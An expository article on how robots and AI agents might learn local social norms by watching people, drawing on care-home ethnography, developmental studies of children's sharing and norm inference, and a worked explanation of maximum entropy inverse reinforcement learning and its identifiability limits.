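# How robots and AI agents learn local social norms by watching people

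## What a local norm is, and what an agent sees of it

A social norm is a community's shared standard for what its members may, must or must not do, and people usually uphold it by how they react to each other. Some norms hold almost everywhere, but many are local, such as how long to wait before speaking or how to greet an elder. People seldom write local norms down, so a stranger learns them mostly by watching. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence want machines to learn a group's norms the same way.

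Suppose a care robot is spending its first day in a home for older people, where it has to take residents to lunch and back to the lounge. Its makers have supplied a floor plan and a list of names, but nobody has told it that one of the dining chairs belongs to a particular resident, that people board the lift in the order they arrived, or that the television stays on the quiz channel until four. The robot, the lift queue and the television rule are invented, but the seat rules are real. Maluf, Cheater and colleagues, in *Structure and agency attributes of residents’ use of dining space during mealtimes*, draw on 266 hours of observation in three care homes in the south-east of England. In the one they call Cedar-Home, staff choose a chair for each new resident, who then keeps it. A resident named Mark told them that if somebody else sat in his chair now, "I think the roof would go off".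 The same dining room had a men's table. When a newcomer, Ronald, came to his first lunch, a nurse seated him with two women, and a colleague then moved him because "men like to sit with men".

### Norms, habits and sanctions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations. A newcomer therefore has to learn whom a rule covers, when it applies and what happens to people who break it, and can get some of these right and others wrong. A robot could learn from Ronald's lunch where to take the next man, but not whether a woman may sit at that table.

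Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use "norm" more narrowly, for behaviour backed by patterns of approval and disapproval that hold across a large group of mostly strangers. They call the habits of a family or a circle of friends conventions of narrow scope, and Mark's chair would presumably be one of these. The wider usage is more convenient for a robot that works in a single building, because people there will get angry if it breaks the rule, whatever theorists call it.

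The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but the entry points out that they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the habit is not a social norm in this sense. From outside, a norm and a mere regularity can look identical. Maluf and colleagues studied Beech-Home, a home for people with advanced dementia, where residents at two tables sat in the same places at every meal. The residents at one table all used wheelchairs, and staff brought them in first and took them out last. Those at the other table would not accept a seat elsewhere with different people. A camera would record the same pattern at both tables and at Mark's, but the first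 results from logistics and the second from personal refusal, and only the pattern at Mark's table is plainly etiquette among the residents.

Psychologists separate descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve of or demand. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed how far the two can diverge by watching 139 hospital visitors return to their cars in a parking garage and find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had covered the floor with litter, 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the floor had been cleaned. Disapproval of littering was widespread in society throughout the study. An agent that recorded only the littered garage would correctly learn that visitors drop paper, but might wrongly conclude that nobody minds.

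Some visitors had just seen a stooge throw a handbill on the ground. In the dirty garage, 54% of them littered, compared with 32% of the other visitors. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the state of the floor had a significantly larger effect on people who had seen the stooge, so the visitors were not simply imitating each other. Cialdini and colleagues interpret this to mean that the litterer drew attention to what everybody else had done.

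Injunctive norms are easiest to see when somebody breaks one. A sanction is a reaction, from a frown or a silence to exclusion, that marks conduct as unacceptable. Leibo and colleagues also count signs of approval as sanctions. *'After mealtime is before mealtime'* (Stöhr, Mayer and Soom Ammann, 2022) describes a sanction in a Vienna nursing home. On her second day there, Stöhr was waiting in the basement with thirteen residents for the only lift that worked. One of them, Mrs Miran, reached her room after the food had been served. A nursing assistant asked her where she had been, told her that only leftovers remained, and gave neither her nor Stöhr a chance to explain. Stöhr writes that the episode taught her some of the ward's implicit rules and that she had better follow them. From a week of punctual lunches, she could have learned that people come on time, but not that they have to.

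However, an agent may not recognise a sanction when it sees one. Leibo and colleagues point out that what counts as a sanction depends partly on convention. People may recognise exclusion nearly everywhere, but a rude gesture has force only where a community has agreed that it is rude. Silence at a meal may be a rebuke, or it may mean that people are enjoying the food.

### Whose norms

Research on norms commonly defines culture as information that passes between people through behaviour rather than genes. This definition does not mention nations, but robotics has mostly equated culture with nation. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2022) object that this ignores subcultures, hides differences of detail and leaves out refugees and stateless people. They regard culture as arising from interaction, and argue that designers therefore cannot program cultural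 behaviour into a robot and have to build one that can take part in the interactions that produce it. *What is 'culture' in cultural robotics?* accepts different definitions depending on the robot's task.

A robot may reasonably use nationality as a first guess when choosing a language to greet someone in, but nationality is useless for predicting whether residents have their own dining chairs. The three English homes were in the same region, yet staff at two of the tables in Beech-Home put residents in a different seat at every meal. A robot that assumed residents in England have their own chairs would be wrong there. The groups at the tables also changed as people arrived, fell ill or left. For a machine that has to fit in, the culture that matters is therefore the changing practice of a particular group, which may be only the people in one dining room.

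### What the record holds and what it leaves out

An observer can record actions (a resident walks to a chair), situations (the time, who is present, which seats are free) and reactions (a protest, a frown). The observer has to infer the aims behind an action, its downsides for the person, what people expect of each other and who belongs to the group.

People's aims are easy to misread. Luke, in the third English home, called a woman at his table "a pain in the neck" but kept eating there every day because he would not give up his seat. A robot that took his attendance as a sign of friendship would be wrong. What people give up to follow a norm can be just as hard to see. In *Residents’ experiences of paternalism in nursing homes*, one resident says of the staff, "I very rarely call on them", and gives this as a reason they get on well. The interviewers found that residents wanted to be "good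 residents", so the fact that someone rarely calls is poor evidence that they need little help.

Sometimes the conduct a norm calls for never appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would find few and infer that the Ik had no norm of sharing, although that norm was the reason they hunted alone.

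People also misjudge each other's views. The same entry reports a study in which every landlord interviewed would have let a flat to an unmarried couple, but thought that only half of other landlords would. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2024) gives the standard name for such errors, pluralistic ignorance, and notes that people may also misstate their own preferences to fit in. So an agent could learn a norm correctly and still be wrong about what the group's members want.

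Only 13 or 14 of Cedar-Home's 33 residents used the dining room. A robot stationed there would have no evidence about the others, or about whether the rules cover visitors or robots.

### A dining room in numbers

In computational models, a state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. A reward function assigns each situation a number, which the agent acts to maximise. Designers commonly build the reward function from features, which are measurable properties of a situation to which they attach a reward. In a game used to study altruism in two groups of players, for example, one feature might be "the other player holds an onion".

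Suppose that a resident comes in to lunch and finds two chairs free. The near one is 2 metres away, but another resident, who has not come down yet, always sits there. The far one is 6 metres away and is nobody's. Let *d* be the distance in metres, and let *u* be 1 if the chair is someone else's regular place and 0 if it is not. The reward for sitting down is then

R = −*d* − *w* × *u*

where the weight *w* expresses, in metres of walking, how much the resident minds taking another person's chair.

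| Chair | *d* | *u* | Reward | If *w* = 0 | If *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 1 | −2 − *w* | −2 | −12 |
| Far | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The best policy is to take the near chair when *w* is 0 and to walk to the far one when *w* is 10. The two are equally good when *w* is 4. An observer who sees the resident walk to the far chair can therefore infer that *w* is probably above 4, but not how far above.

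The observer's job is harder than the example suggests. A robot can't get *u* from a single snapshot, because it has to watch several meals before it can tell that a chair is somebody's. A designer also had to think of including *u*. If distance were the robot's only feature, it would see a frail person pass a free chair and could only treat that as an error.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) discuss the well-known case of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray telephones. A reward function for a clean room is easy to write, but it is hard to include everything people take for granted about cleaning. They argue that language models have largely removed this difficulty, because their general knowledge already includes the fact that a telephone is more likely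 than a wrapper to belong to someone. The argument is convincing for common sense of that sort, but it does not extend to Mark's chair. General knowledge about dining rooms does not include who sits where in this one, so the robot will have to ask or watch.

### Copying and inferring

What a robot learns from watching people depends on what it tries to extract. The simplest approach is to copy actions. The agent takes demonstrations, which are recordings of someone's behaviour, and does what the person did in each situation. A robot that copied Mark would park itself at Mark's place, which the rule forbids everyone else to do.

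Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it, as the observer did with *w*. Because the weight is on a feature rather than a particular chair, the agent can apply it to chairs it has never seen anyone choose.

An agent can also look for an explicit rule, such as "do not sit in another resident's regular place". Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes methods that reason with obligations, permissions and prohibitions as transparent, but finds that they often struggle in large and uncertain environments.

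An agent can also learn from sanctions, by avoiding whatever draws a protest. Engineers often turn the protest into a numerical penalty. This method copes well with complex environments, but Alcaraz notes that it gives no guarantee of what the agent has learned. Leibo and colleagues treat a sanction as information about what a community accepts, so a bystander who is not penalized can learn from it too, even when the norm serves no material purpose.

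Psychologists have not settled which of these forms norms take in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some posit sentence-like rules in the mind and others stored maps of where rewards lie. Westra and Andrews (2022) suggest that some norms may exist only as recurrent patterns of interaction, not in anyone's head. There may well be no single correct format for a machine to aim at. Whatever the format, an agent that only copies has no guess at the reason for an action, and it needs one when it meets a situation that nobody has demonstrated.

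### Two kinds of transfer

Transfer within a community means applying a norm learned from a group to new situations in that same group. In Luke's home, the dining room and the television lounge share one large room, so a robot that has learned the seats at lunch must decide whether the armchairs have owners too, and it cannot assume either answer. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral and at a party. They found that the norm for a behaviour depends on the situation as well as on the society.

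Transfer across communities means using what an agent learned in one group to act well, or to learn faster, in another. Mark's rule would fail at two tables in Beech-Home. Something more general might transfer, such as the habit of noting over several meals who sits where and what happens when someone takes the wrong chair. A learner might also exploit some regularities in how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies with a more individualistic morality were more permissive in general, but stricter about behaviour that is inconsiderate in a particular situation. Their respondents had a mean age of 27 and more than half were students, so the averages are a weak guide to a dining room where the mean age is 90. The researchers also compared 26 of the societies with data from twenty years earlier and found that norms had on the whole become more permissive, so even a robot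 that never leaves the building may have to relearn the norms there.

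## How children pick up the norms around them

Children also start out not knowing the local norms, but by about age ten they share with others much as the adults around them do. Some people who build norm-learning machines have used children as a model. I-LABS, a child-development institute at the University of Washington, says in *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* that its research on toddlers inspired a project in which software agents learned altruism from adults playing a video game. Andrew Meltzoff, the institute's co-director, says in the same piece that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". If he is right, machines might learn much about local norms just by watching people.

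### Fruit for a stranger

The toddler study, *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), tested 96 infants in Seattle, all 19 months old. A man the child had met minutes before held up a piece of fruit, fumbled it, and dropped it onto a tray on the child's side of a table. He then reached for it for 20 seconds without asking for help. With the control group, he tossed the fruit onto the tray on purpose and did not reach for it. In the first experiment, 14 of the 24 infants who saw him reaching handed him at least one piece, compared with 1 of the 24 controls.

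For the second experiment, parents brought in new infants just before a meal or snack was due. These infants licked or ate the fruit on 24% of trials, compared with 9% in the first experiment, so the timing had made it more tempting. Even so, 9 of 24 gave some to the man who was reaching, while none of the 24 controls did. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave fruit handed over all four pieces.

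This behaviour may be better described as helping than as sharing. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review, classes the task as targeted helping, because a man drops something and a child returns it. It is also doubtful that a norm was involved. The man kept a neutral face whatever the child did, and according to *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, most accounts hold that children come to understand norms in their third year, and these infants were younger. The experiments show an early willingness to give, which a community's norms might later build on.

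The machine builders were interested in how giving varied with family background. Infants with siblings gave fruit on about 14 percentage points more of the trials than infants without, and infants from Asian or Hispanic families gave on about 31 points more than the rest. Barragan and colleagues combined those two backgrounds because social psychologists describe both cultures as placing a high value on connectedness. However, parents had described only 4 of the 96 infants as Asian and 6 as Hispanic or Latino, with another 14 as multiracial. Only half the infants saw the man reach, and hardly any of the others gave him anything, so the larger figure probably rests on a handful of children. The researchers urge caution about it, but I-LABS repeats the finding without the caution. The researchers did not record family income. They also did not observe the infants at home, so the study cannot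 show whether the infants learned to be generous by watching their parents.

### From one action to a rule

By age three, children treat some of the actions they see as the way things ought to be done. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested 48 three-year-olds in German daycare centres. Each child saw a woman take two unfamiliar objects out of a bag and do something pointless with them, such as pushing one along with the other. A third of the children saw her do it for their benefit, with eye contact and a "Look!". Another third saw a stranger do it on purpose at a separate table, and the rest saw a stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!". A puppet then got the same result in a different way.

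The researchers counted a reaction as protest only if the child treated the woman's way as the standard. "You should not do it this way!" counted, as did showing the puppet the woman's way or telling on it to an adult, but a bare "No!" did not. The accidental version helps rule out the possibility that children simply enjoyed correcting puppets, since they would then have done so whether or not the woman had meant to push the object. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds infer norms, and enforce them on others, even when no adult has hinted that there is a right way to act. In a second experiment, they replaced the tools with junk from a rubbish bag to remove any suggestion that the objects had a proper use.

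There was no norm in that room, so the children were mistaken. The mistake does little harm when a three-year-old makes it, because someone will soon correct her, but it would be more serious in a machine that nobody corrects.

Children pay attention to how people present a choice. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. After the children picked the items they liked, they heard someone endorse different ones, either as the convention or as a personal preference. They gave up their own choice more often when they heard the convention, even when the speaker was another child, so obedience to adults cannot be the whole explanation. Disapproval that children merely witness may influence them less. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation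 by Young Children* reports that a group's actions influenced young children more than its reactions did.

Children also copy useless steps, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. According to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults copy needless actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, while researchers have found no such tendency in chimpanzees or orangutans. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one possible explanation, that children wrongly believe the useless step has an effect. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* describes another, that children want to belong and so act like the person in front of them.

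The conditions under which children stop copying partly support the second explanation. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* reviews a study in which children learned to make a bead necklace from someone who touched each bead to her forehead. They copied the touch only if they heard something like "everyone here always does this". Children also copy less when the demonstrator has left, is a puppet or a single peer, or belongs to another group. However, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, found that 89 preschoolers copied a wrongdoer no less than a person who had helped the victim. The children preferred to copy the helper once they knew that there was more than one way to do the task. Children therefore seem to copy by default and to stop selectively when they can see an alternative.

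### When sharing becomes local

Researchers have to compare societies to show that children adopt the norms of their own community in particular, which none of these experiments does. House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, gave 326 children aged 3 to 14 two kinds of choice about food treats. In the first, a child could take two treats and leave a partner with none, or take one and give one. In the second, the child got one treat either way and decided whether the partner got one too. The children came from six societies, including Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia and city-dwellers in Los Angeles, and 120 adults from five of these societies were offered the same choices.

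When giving took nothing away from them, children gave steadily more as they got older, and this differed little between societies. When giving meant keeping less for themselves, children in every society gave less as they approached middle childhood. Their behaviour then diverged between societies as it moved towards that of the local adults. An agent that watched people give only when they lost nothing by it would therefore learn little about which society it was in.

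*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) repeated the costly choice with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies. This time the recipient was anonymous and absent. About 54% of the American adults chose the equal split, compared with 20% of adults among both the Shuar in Ecuador and the Hadza in Tanzania. Children's choices began to follow those of local adults at about age eight, and the link became statistically reliable at about ten.

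To find out why, the researchers showed children in six of the societies a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the choice. The adult said that the equal split was right and the selfish option wrong, or the reverse, or, in a neutral version, that both were fine. Compared with the neutral video, the generous message roughly quadrupled the odds of an equal split, and the selfish one cut them by nearly two thirds. In four societies, children responded reliably to the generous message from about six or seven, and more strongly as they grew older. In Berlin and Phoenix, they already responded reliably at four, but at that age they did not yet choose like local adults when left to themselves. House and colleagues suggest that these younger children may have taken the message simply as what adults wanted from them. They think the main change in middle childhood is a growing willingness to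 give something up to follow a norm.

Adults' choices and adults' opinions about which message was correct each predicted children's choices, but neither was a reliable predictor when both were in the same statistical model. The study therefore does not settle whether children follow what adults do or what adults approve of. Some communities also had no single standard for children to converge on. In Pune, India, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, adults were divided about evenly over which message was correct, and older children were less generous than the adults.

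Some aspects of fairness vary more across societies than others. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of treats or reject it, in which case neither child got anything. In all seven societies, children came to reject getting one treat when their partner got four, starting at ages ranging from 4–6 in the United States and Canada to about 10 in Mexico. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did they also come to reject getting four when their partner got one, and this happened later. An agent that learned the first pattern in one of these societies could apply it in another with some confidence, but not the second. The study included no foragers or herders, and Blake and colleagues note that the second pattern may appear after childhood in other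 places.

Comparisons between distant countries also mix up norms with wealth, schooling and climate. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, avoided much of this problem by studying two peoples who share villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among BaYaka foragers, anyone may ask for a share of what someone else has. Bandongo fisher-farmers treat goods as family property and keep track of debts. The researchers expected children to learn how to share with their own people before learning how to share with the other group, but their experiment with 179 children and adults did not support this.

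Lew-Levy and colleagues conclude that children learn both kinds of norm by middle childhood, but their data give only a rough idea of the age. The average estimates range from 11.5 to 13.3 years, with uncertainty from about 5 to 20. In the statistical model, the starting rate of sharing was also 42% and the adult rates were between 36% and 45%, so there was very little change whose timing could be estimated. An anonymous choice between sweets may not capture the norms that matter in these villages, which concern particular relatives, partners and debts.

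### Sizing up an unfamiliar neighbourhood

A robot entering a new building is in a different position from a child growing up in one place. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) offers the closest parallel to the robot's position. In the study, 99 Boston-area children aged 9 to 11 watched a slideshow about an invented "Neighborhood X". Half saw residents behaving well, for instance cleaning off graffiti, and half saw them behaving badly, for instance spraying it. The children then estimated how many residents would do various things, including three that the slides had not shown, such as recycling and keeping a neighbour's misdelivered package. The two groups' estimates differed sharply, even for those three.

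The slides also affected what the children did. Each child split 13 quarters with an unseen child from the neighbourhood. The median gift was five in the bad version and six in the good one, although no slide had shown anyone giving money. The children's beliefs about their own neighbourhood predicted how much they later helped the experimenters with a tedious task, but their beliefs about Neighborhood X did not. Their views of what is acceptable had not changed.

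The children applied what they had learned within the same community, but not to other communities. They may have transferred only a general impression that people in a place are nice or nasty, which would produce the same answers about recycling and packages but would not help anyone work out which chair belongs to Mark.

### Three models of the learner

Cognitive scientists have tried to describe this learning precisely enough to run on a computer. In *Theory of Mind as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger argues that people read each other's minds by working back from actions to rewards and costs, assuming that others choose what is worth the effort to them:

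utility = reward − cost

If a girl climbs a high wall for an apple, she must want it a lot. If she leaves it there, she may not like apples or she may be a poor climber, and an observer needs to know one of these to infer the other. In experiments that Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz published in 2015, five- and six-year-olds could infer either one from the other. These results fit the theory's qualitative predictions, but researchers have mainly compared its numerical predictions with adults' judgements. The theory also describes how we understand individuals, and does not by itself explain why a child would adopt anyone else's values.

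Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum address that in *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017). Their learner assumes that people care about others' welfare to different degrees. In a simplified form with two people, the value of an outcome to the person choosing is

U = own reward + *α* × other's reward

where *α* is the weight the chooser gives to the other person. Applied to the choices that House and colleagues offered, the formula suggests why free and costly giving looked so different. Let one treat be worth 1 and a second treat another 0.5. In the free choice, giving is worth 1 + *α* and not giving is worth 1, so anyone with a weight above zero will give. In the costly choice, giving is still worth 1 + *α* but keeping both treats is worth 1.5, so only people with a weight above 0.5 will give. Two societies with typical weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would look alike in the first case and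 quite different in the second.

The learner estimates these weights from what people do. It also looks for a broader principle behind them, such as favouring relatives or counting everyone equally, so that it can predict how someone will treat a stranger. Then it sets its own weights, moving them towards those of the people it values and adjusting them to fit its own attachments. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this model in simulations. They drew on findings about children to design it but did not fit it to children's data.

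A third approach concerns how widely a rule applies. Suppose 12 people are eating lunch, four of them at one table, and a newcomer hears three rebukes for humming, all aimed at that table. If the rule covers the whole room and everyone is equally likely to hum and be told off, the chance that all three rebukes land there is (4/12)³, or 1 in 27. If the rule covers only that table, the chance is 1. A newcomer who first thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 96% sure that the rule is local. This result depends heavily on everyone being equally likely to be told off. If a nurse always stood beside that table, the same three rebukes would occur even under a room-wide rule.

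Partington, Nichols and Kushnir tested whether people reason like this in *Rational Learners and Parochial Norms* (2023) by showing them members of unfamiliar groups breaking an invented rule. Children of seven and eight used the statistical evidence to decide whether the rule covered one group or both. Five- and six-year-olds tended to think it covered everyone, whatever the evidence, much as the three-year-olds in Germany insisted that a puppet push things the way a stranger had. In this study, the researchers compared children's answers directly with a model's predictions, and the two did not fully match. Both children and adults chose the wider rule more often than a calculation without a built-in preference would predict.

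### Correction, teaching and belonging

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025), a University of Washington article, Meltzoff and his colleagues compare inverse reinforcement learning to how children learn by observing and interacting with people in their culture. The comparison is reasonable for observation but much weaker for interaction, because the researchers trained their agents on recorded games, in which nobody could respond to what an agent did. Meltzoff calls the work a "proof of concept".

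People respond to what children do all the time. A Bandongo woman told Lew-Levy and colleagues that her father once found her eating everything she had cooked, and told her to give some to others, even if only a little. She realised that if she did not share, nobody would share with her. From one meal she learned the rule, how little would satisfy it, and what would happen if she ignored it. Someone who only watched would need to see many meals to work that out, and might never see anyone break the rule.

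Communities differ in how much of this learning comes from teaching. When the researchers asked adults how they had learned to share with their own people, 77% of the BaYaka mentioned observation or imitation, while 63% of the Bandongo mentioned instruction. The Bandongo rules have more conditions, which may make them harder to learn by watching. Adults recalling their childhoods probably also underreport teaching. No BaYaka adult mentioned being sent to share food, yet the researchers had seen children carrying plates to other households every evening, so some of what children seem to pick up untaught comes from practice that adults arranged.

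Children also have a reason to care how well they learn local norms, because they will depend on the people around them for years. They copy more from members of their own group. An agent that maximises a reward function inferred from strangers' behaviour has no such reason to care unless its designers supply one.

The children who picked up the norms of Neighborhood X so quickly had already lived among neighbours for at least nine years, and 57% of them had lived in the same neighbourhood since infancy. An agent trained on a single game has no comparable background. A language model has never had to live in a neighbourhood either, but its training text describes a great many of them, which narrows the gap.

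## Inferring a group's values with inverse reinforcement learning

If the demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) come from many members of a group, the reward function it infers roughly describes what the group as a whole cares about. Researchers have used IRL this way to compare how altruistic two groups of players were in a cooking game.

### From visits to rewards

A standard version of the method is maximum entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They had the road map, so they knew the states (road segments) and the actions (turns at junctions). They chose 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns, but did not know how much the drivers minded each one.

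The reward for a path is the weighted total of its features:

reward(path) = *θ* · f(path)

Here f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, and *θ* lists the weights. For a resident crossing a dining room, f might contain the metres walked and the number of other people's chairs taken. The algorithm begins with a guess at *θ* and uses it to predict behaviour:

P(path) = exp(*θ* · f(path)) / Z

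Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. People in this model usually take high-reward paths but sometimes take lower-reward ones, so a few odd choices do not change the estimate much.

The algorithm then calculates how often someone who behaved like this would visit each state. There are too many paths to list, so it works backwards from the end, adding up for each state the exponentiated rewards of every path that could follow. These totals give the probability of each action in each state. The algorithm then works forwards from the beginning, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state.

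Finally, the algorithm compares these expected visits with the observed ones and corrects the weights in the direction of the gradient:

gradient = Σ (observed visits to *s* − expected visits to *s*) × f(*s*)

The sum runs over all states *s*, and f(*s*) lists the features of each. If people took other residents' chairs less often than predicted, the algorithm lowers the weight on taking them. It then predicts again with the new weights, and repeats these steps until its predictions match the observations.

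### Two groups and a treat

An invented example with a single kind of choice makes the procedure easier to follow. Suppose that people in one group repeatedly choose between keeping a treat and sharing it, and that they share 20% of the time. Only the difference in reward between the two options affects the prediction, so let keeping be worth 0 and sharing be worth *r*. Then

P(share) = exp(*r*) / (exp(*r*) + 1)

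The first guess is *r* = 0, which predicts that people share half the time. They share less than that, so *r* has to fall. If each correction is four times the difference between the observed and predicted proportions, the guesses develop like this:

| Round | Guess at *r* | Predicted sharing | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | −30.0 points |
| 2 | −1.20 | 23.1% | −3.1 points |
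| 3 | −1.33 | 21.0% | −1.0 points |
| 4 | −1.37 | 20.3% | −0.3 points |

The guesses settle at ln(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39. If another group shares in 10% of its choices, the same procedure ends at ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.20. People in the first group therefore value sharing about 1.39 less than keeping, and people in the second value it about 2.20 less.

The method is named for how it chooses among predictions that fit the observations equally well. Suppose the 20% is an average over equal numbers of lunches and suppers. The group might share 20% of the time at both meals, or 40% at lunch and never at supper. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability over the possibilities, and the method picks the prediction with the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages. Here that is 20% at both meals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field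 Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes such a choice as the least biased explanation of the data. It is a sensible default, but local norms are often exceptions like sharing only at lunch. The agent can learn that norm only if its designer has included the meal as a feature.

The method needs a small change when actions have uncertain outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a version in which each choice depends only on what the person could have known at the time. According to *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the two versions are identical when the outcome of every action is certain.

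Assigning probabilities to whole paths also avoids a bias that arises when a model assigns them one turn at a time. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin along the same road. Such a model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, with different figures for the journey back. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third in both directions.

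For their main test, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival form of IRL. The advantage over other IRL methods was small but statistically significant. The researchers assumed that drivers weigh features in the same way wherever they are going, which allowed them to learn from some trips and predict others. They also fitted a single set of weights to all 25 drivers, which describes the group but would hide any division within it.

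### Rewards from a neural network

A weighted sum of features cannot express every rule. Suppose taking someone's chair is wrong only when its owner is in the building. Neither "the chair has an owner" nor "the owner is in the building" should be penalized on its own, so both weights should be zero. But then the combination has no penalty either, unless a designer adds it as a separate feature.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted total with a neural network *g*, which turns the features of a state into a reward. The algorithm still compares observed with expected visits. It then treats the difference at each state as an error in that state's reward, and passes the error back through the network to adjust the network's parameters *θ*:

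gradient = Σ (observed visits to *s* − expected visits to *s*) × ∂*g*(f(*s*), *θ*)/∂*θ*

If the network has a single linear layer, this is the same as the 2008 method. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested larger networks on simulated tasks, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. The networks did about as well as the best existing methods on an established benchmark, and better on a new one in which the true reward depended on complicated combinations of features. The researchers also gave a network the surroundings of each state as input, so that it could learn spatial features that nobody had specified. However, a more flexible reward function can fit the same behaviour in more ways.

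### One behaviour, many rewards

The figures of 1.39 and 2.20 depend on an assumption about how consistently people choose what they prefer. If *β* stands for that consistency, the model becomes

P(share) = exp(*βr*) / (exp(*βr*) + 1)

When *β* is 0, people choose at random, and when it is large they almost always take the better option. The first group's 20% determines only the product *βr*, which is −1.39. If *β* is 1, then *r* is −1.39, as before. If *β* is 2, meaning the group chooses more consistently, then *r* is only −0.69. More records of the same choice would make the 20% more precise, but they would not show which explanation is right.

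This is a particular problem when comparing groups. Suppose the group that shares 10% of the time chooses twice as consistently as the other group. Its *r* is then −1.10, compared with −1.39 for the other group, so the people who share half as often mind sharing less. An agent that assumed both groups were equally consistent would wrongly conclude that they mind it more.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. One way to choose among them is to pick the one that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes this approach as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the rest.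 Ziebart and colleagues point out that there is often no such function when people behave imperfectly. In the sharing example, maximum entropy IRL rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that would predict 50% sharing, but it cannot determine *β*.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns a person's wants into actions. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In the sharing example, *β* could be −1 and *r* could be +1.39. The group would then love sharing but systematically tend to act against that preference. No number of observed choices can rule out this absurd explanation.

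Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot work out people's preferences just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. One is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included. An observer therefore needs assumptions about which actions are mistakes and which reflect real preferences, and cannot get all of these from behaviour.

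In practice, researchers assume a particular planner, and it may be the wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how robust the standard models are to wrong assumptions. A wrong value for *β* does limited harm within a single group, because it scales all the rewards by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. None of the standard models is robust to errors about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to.

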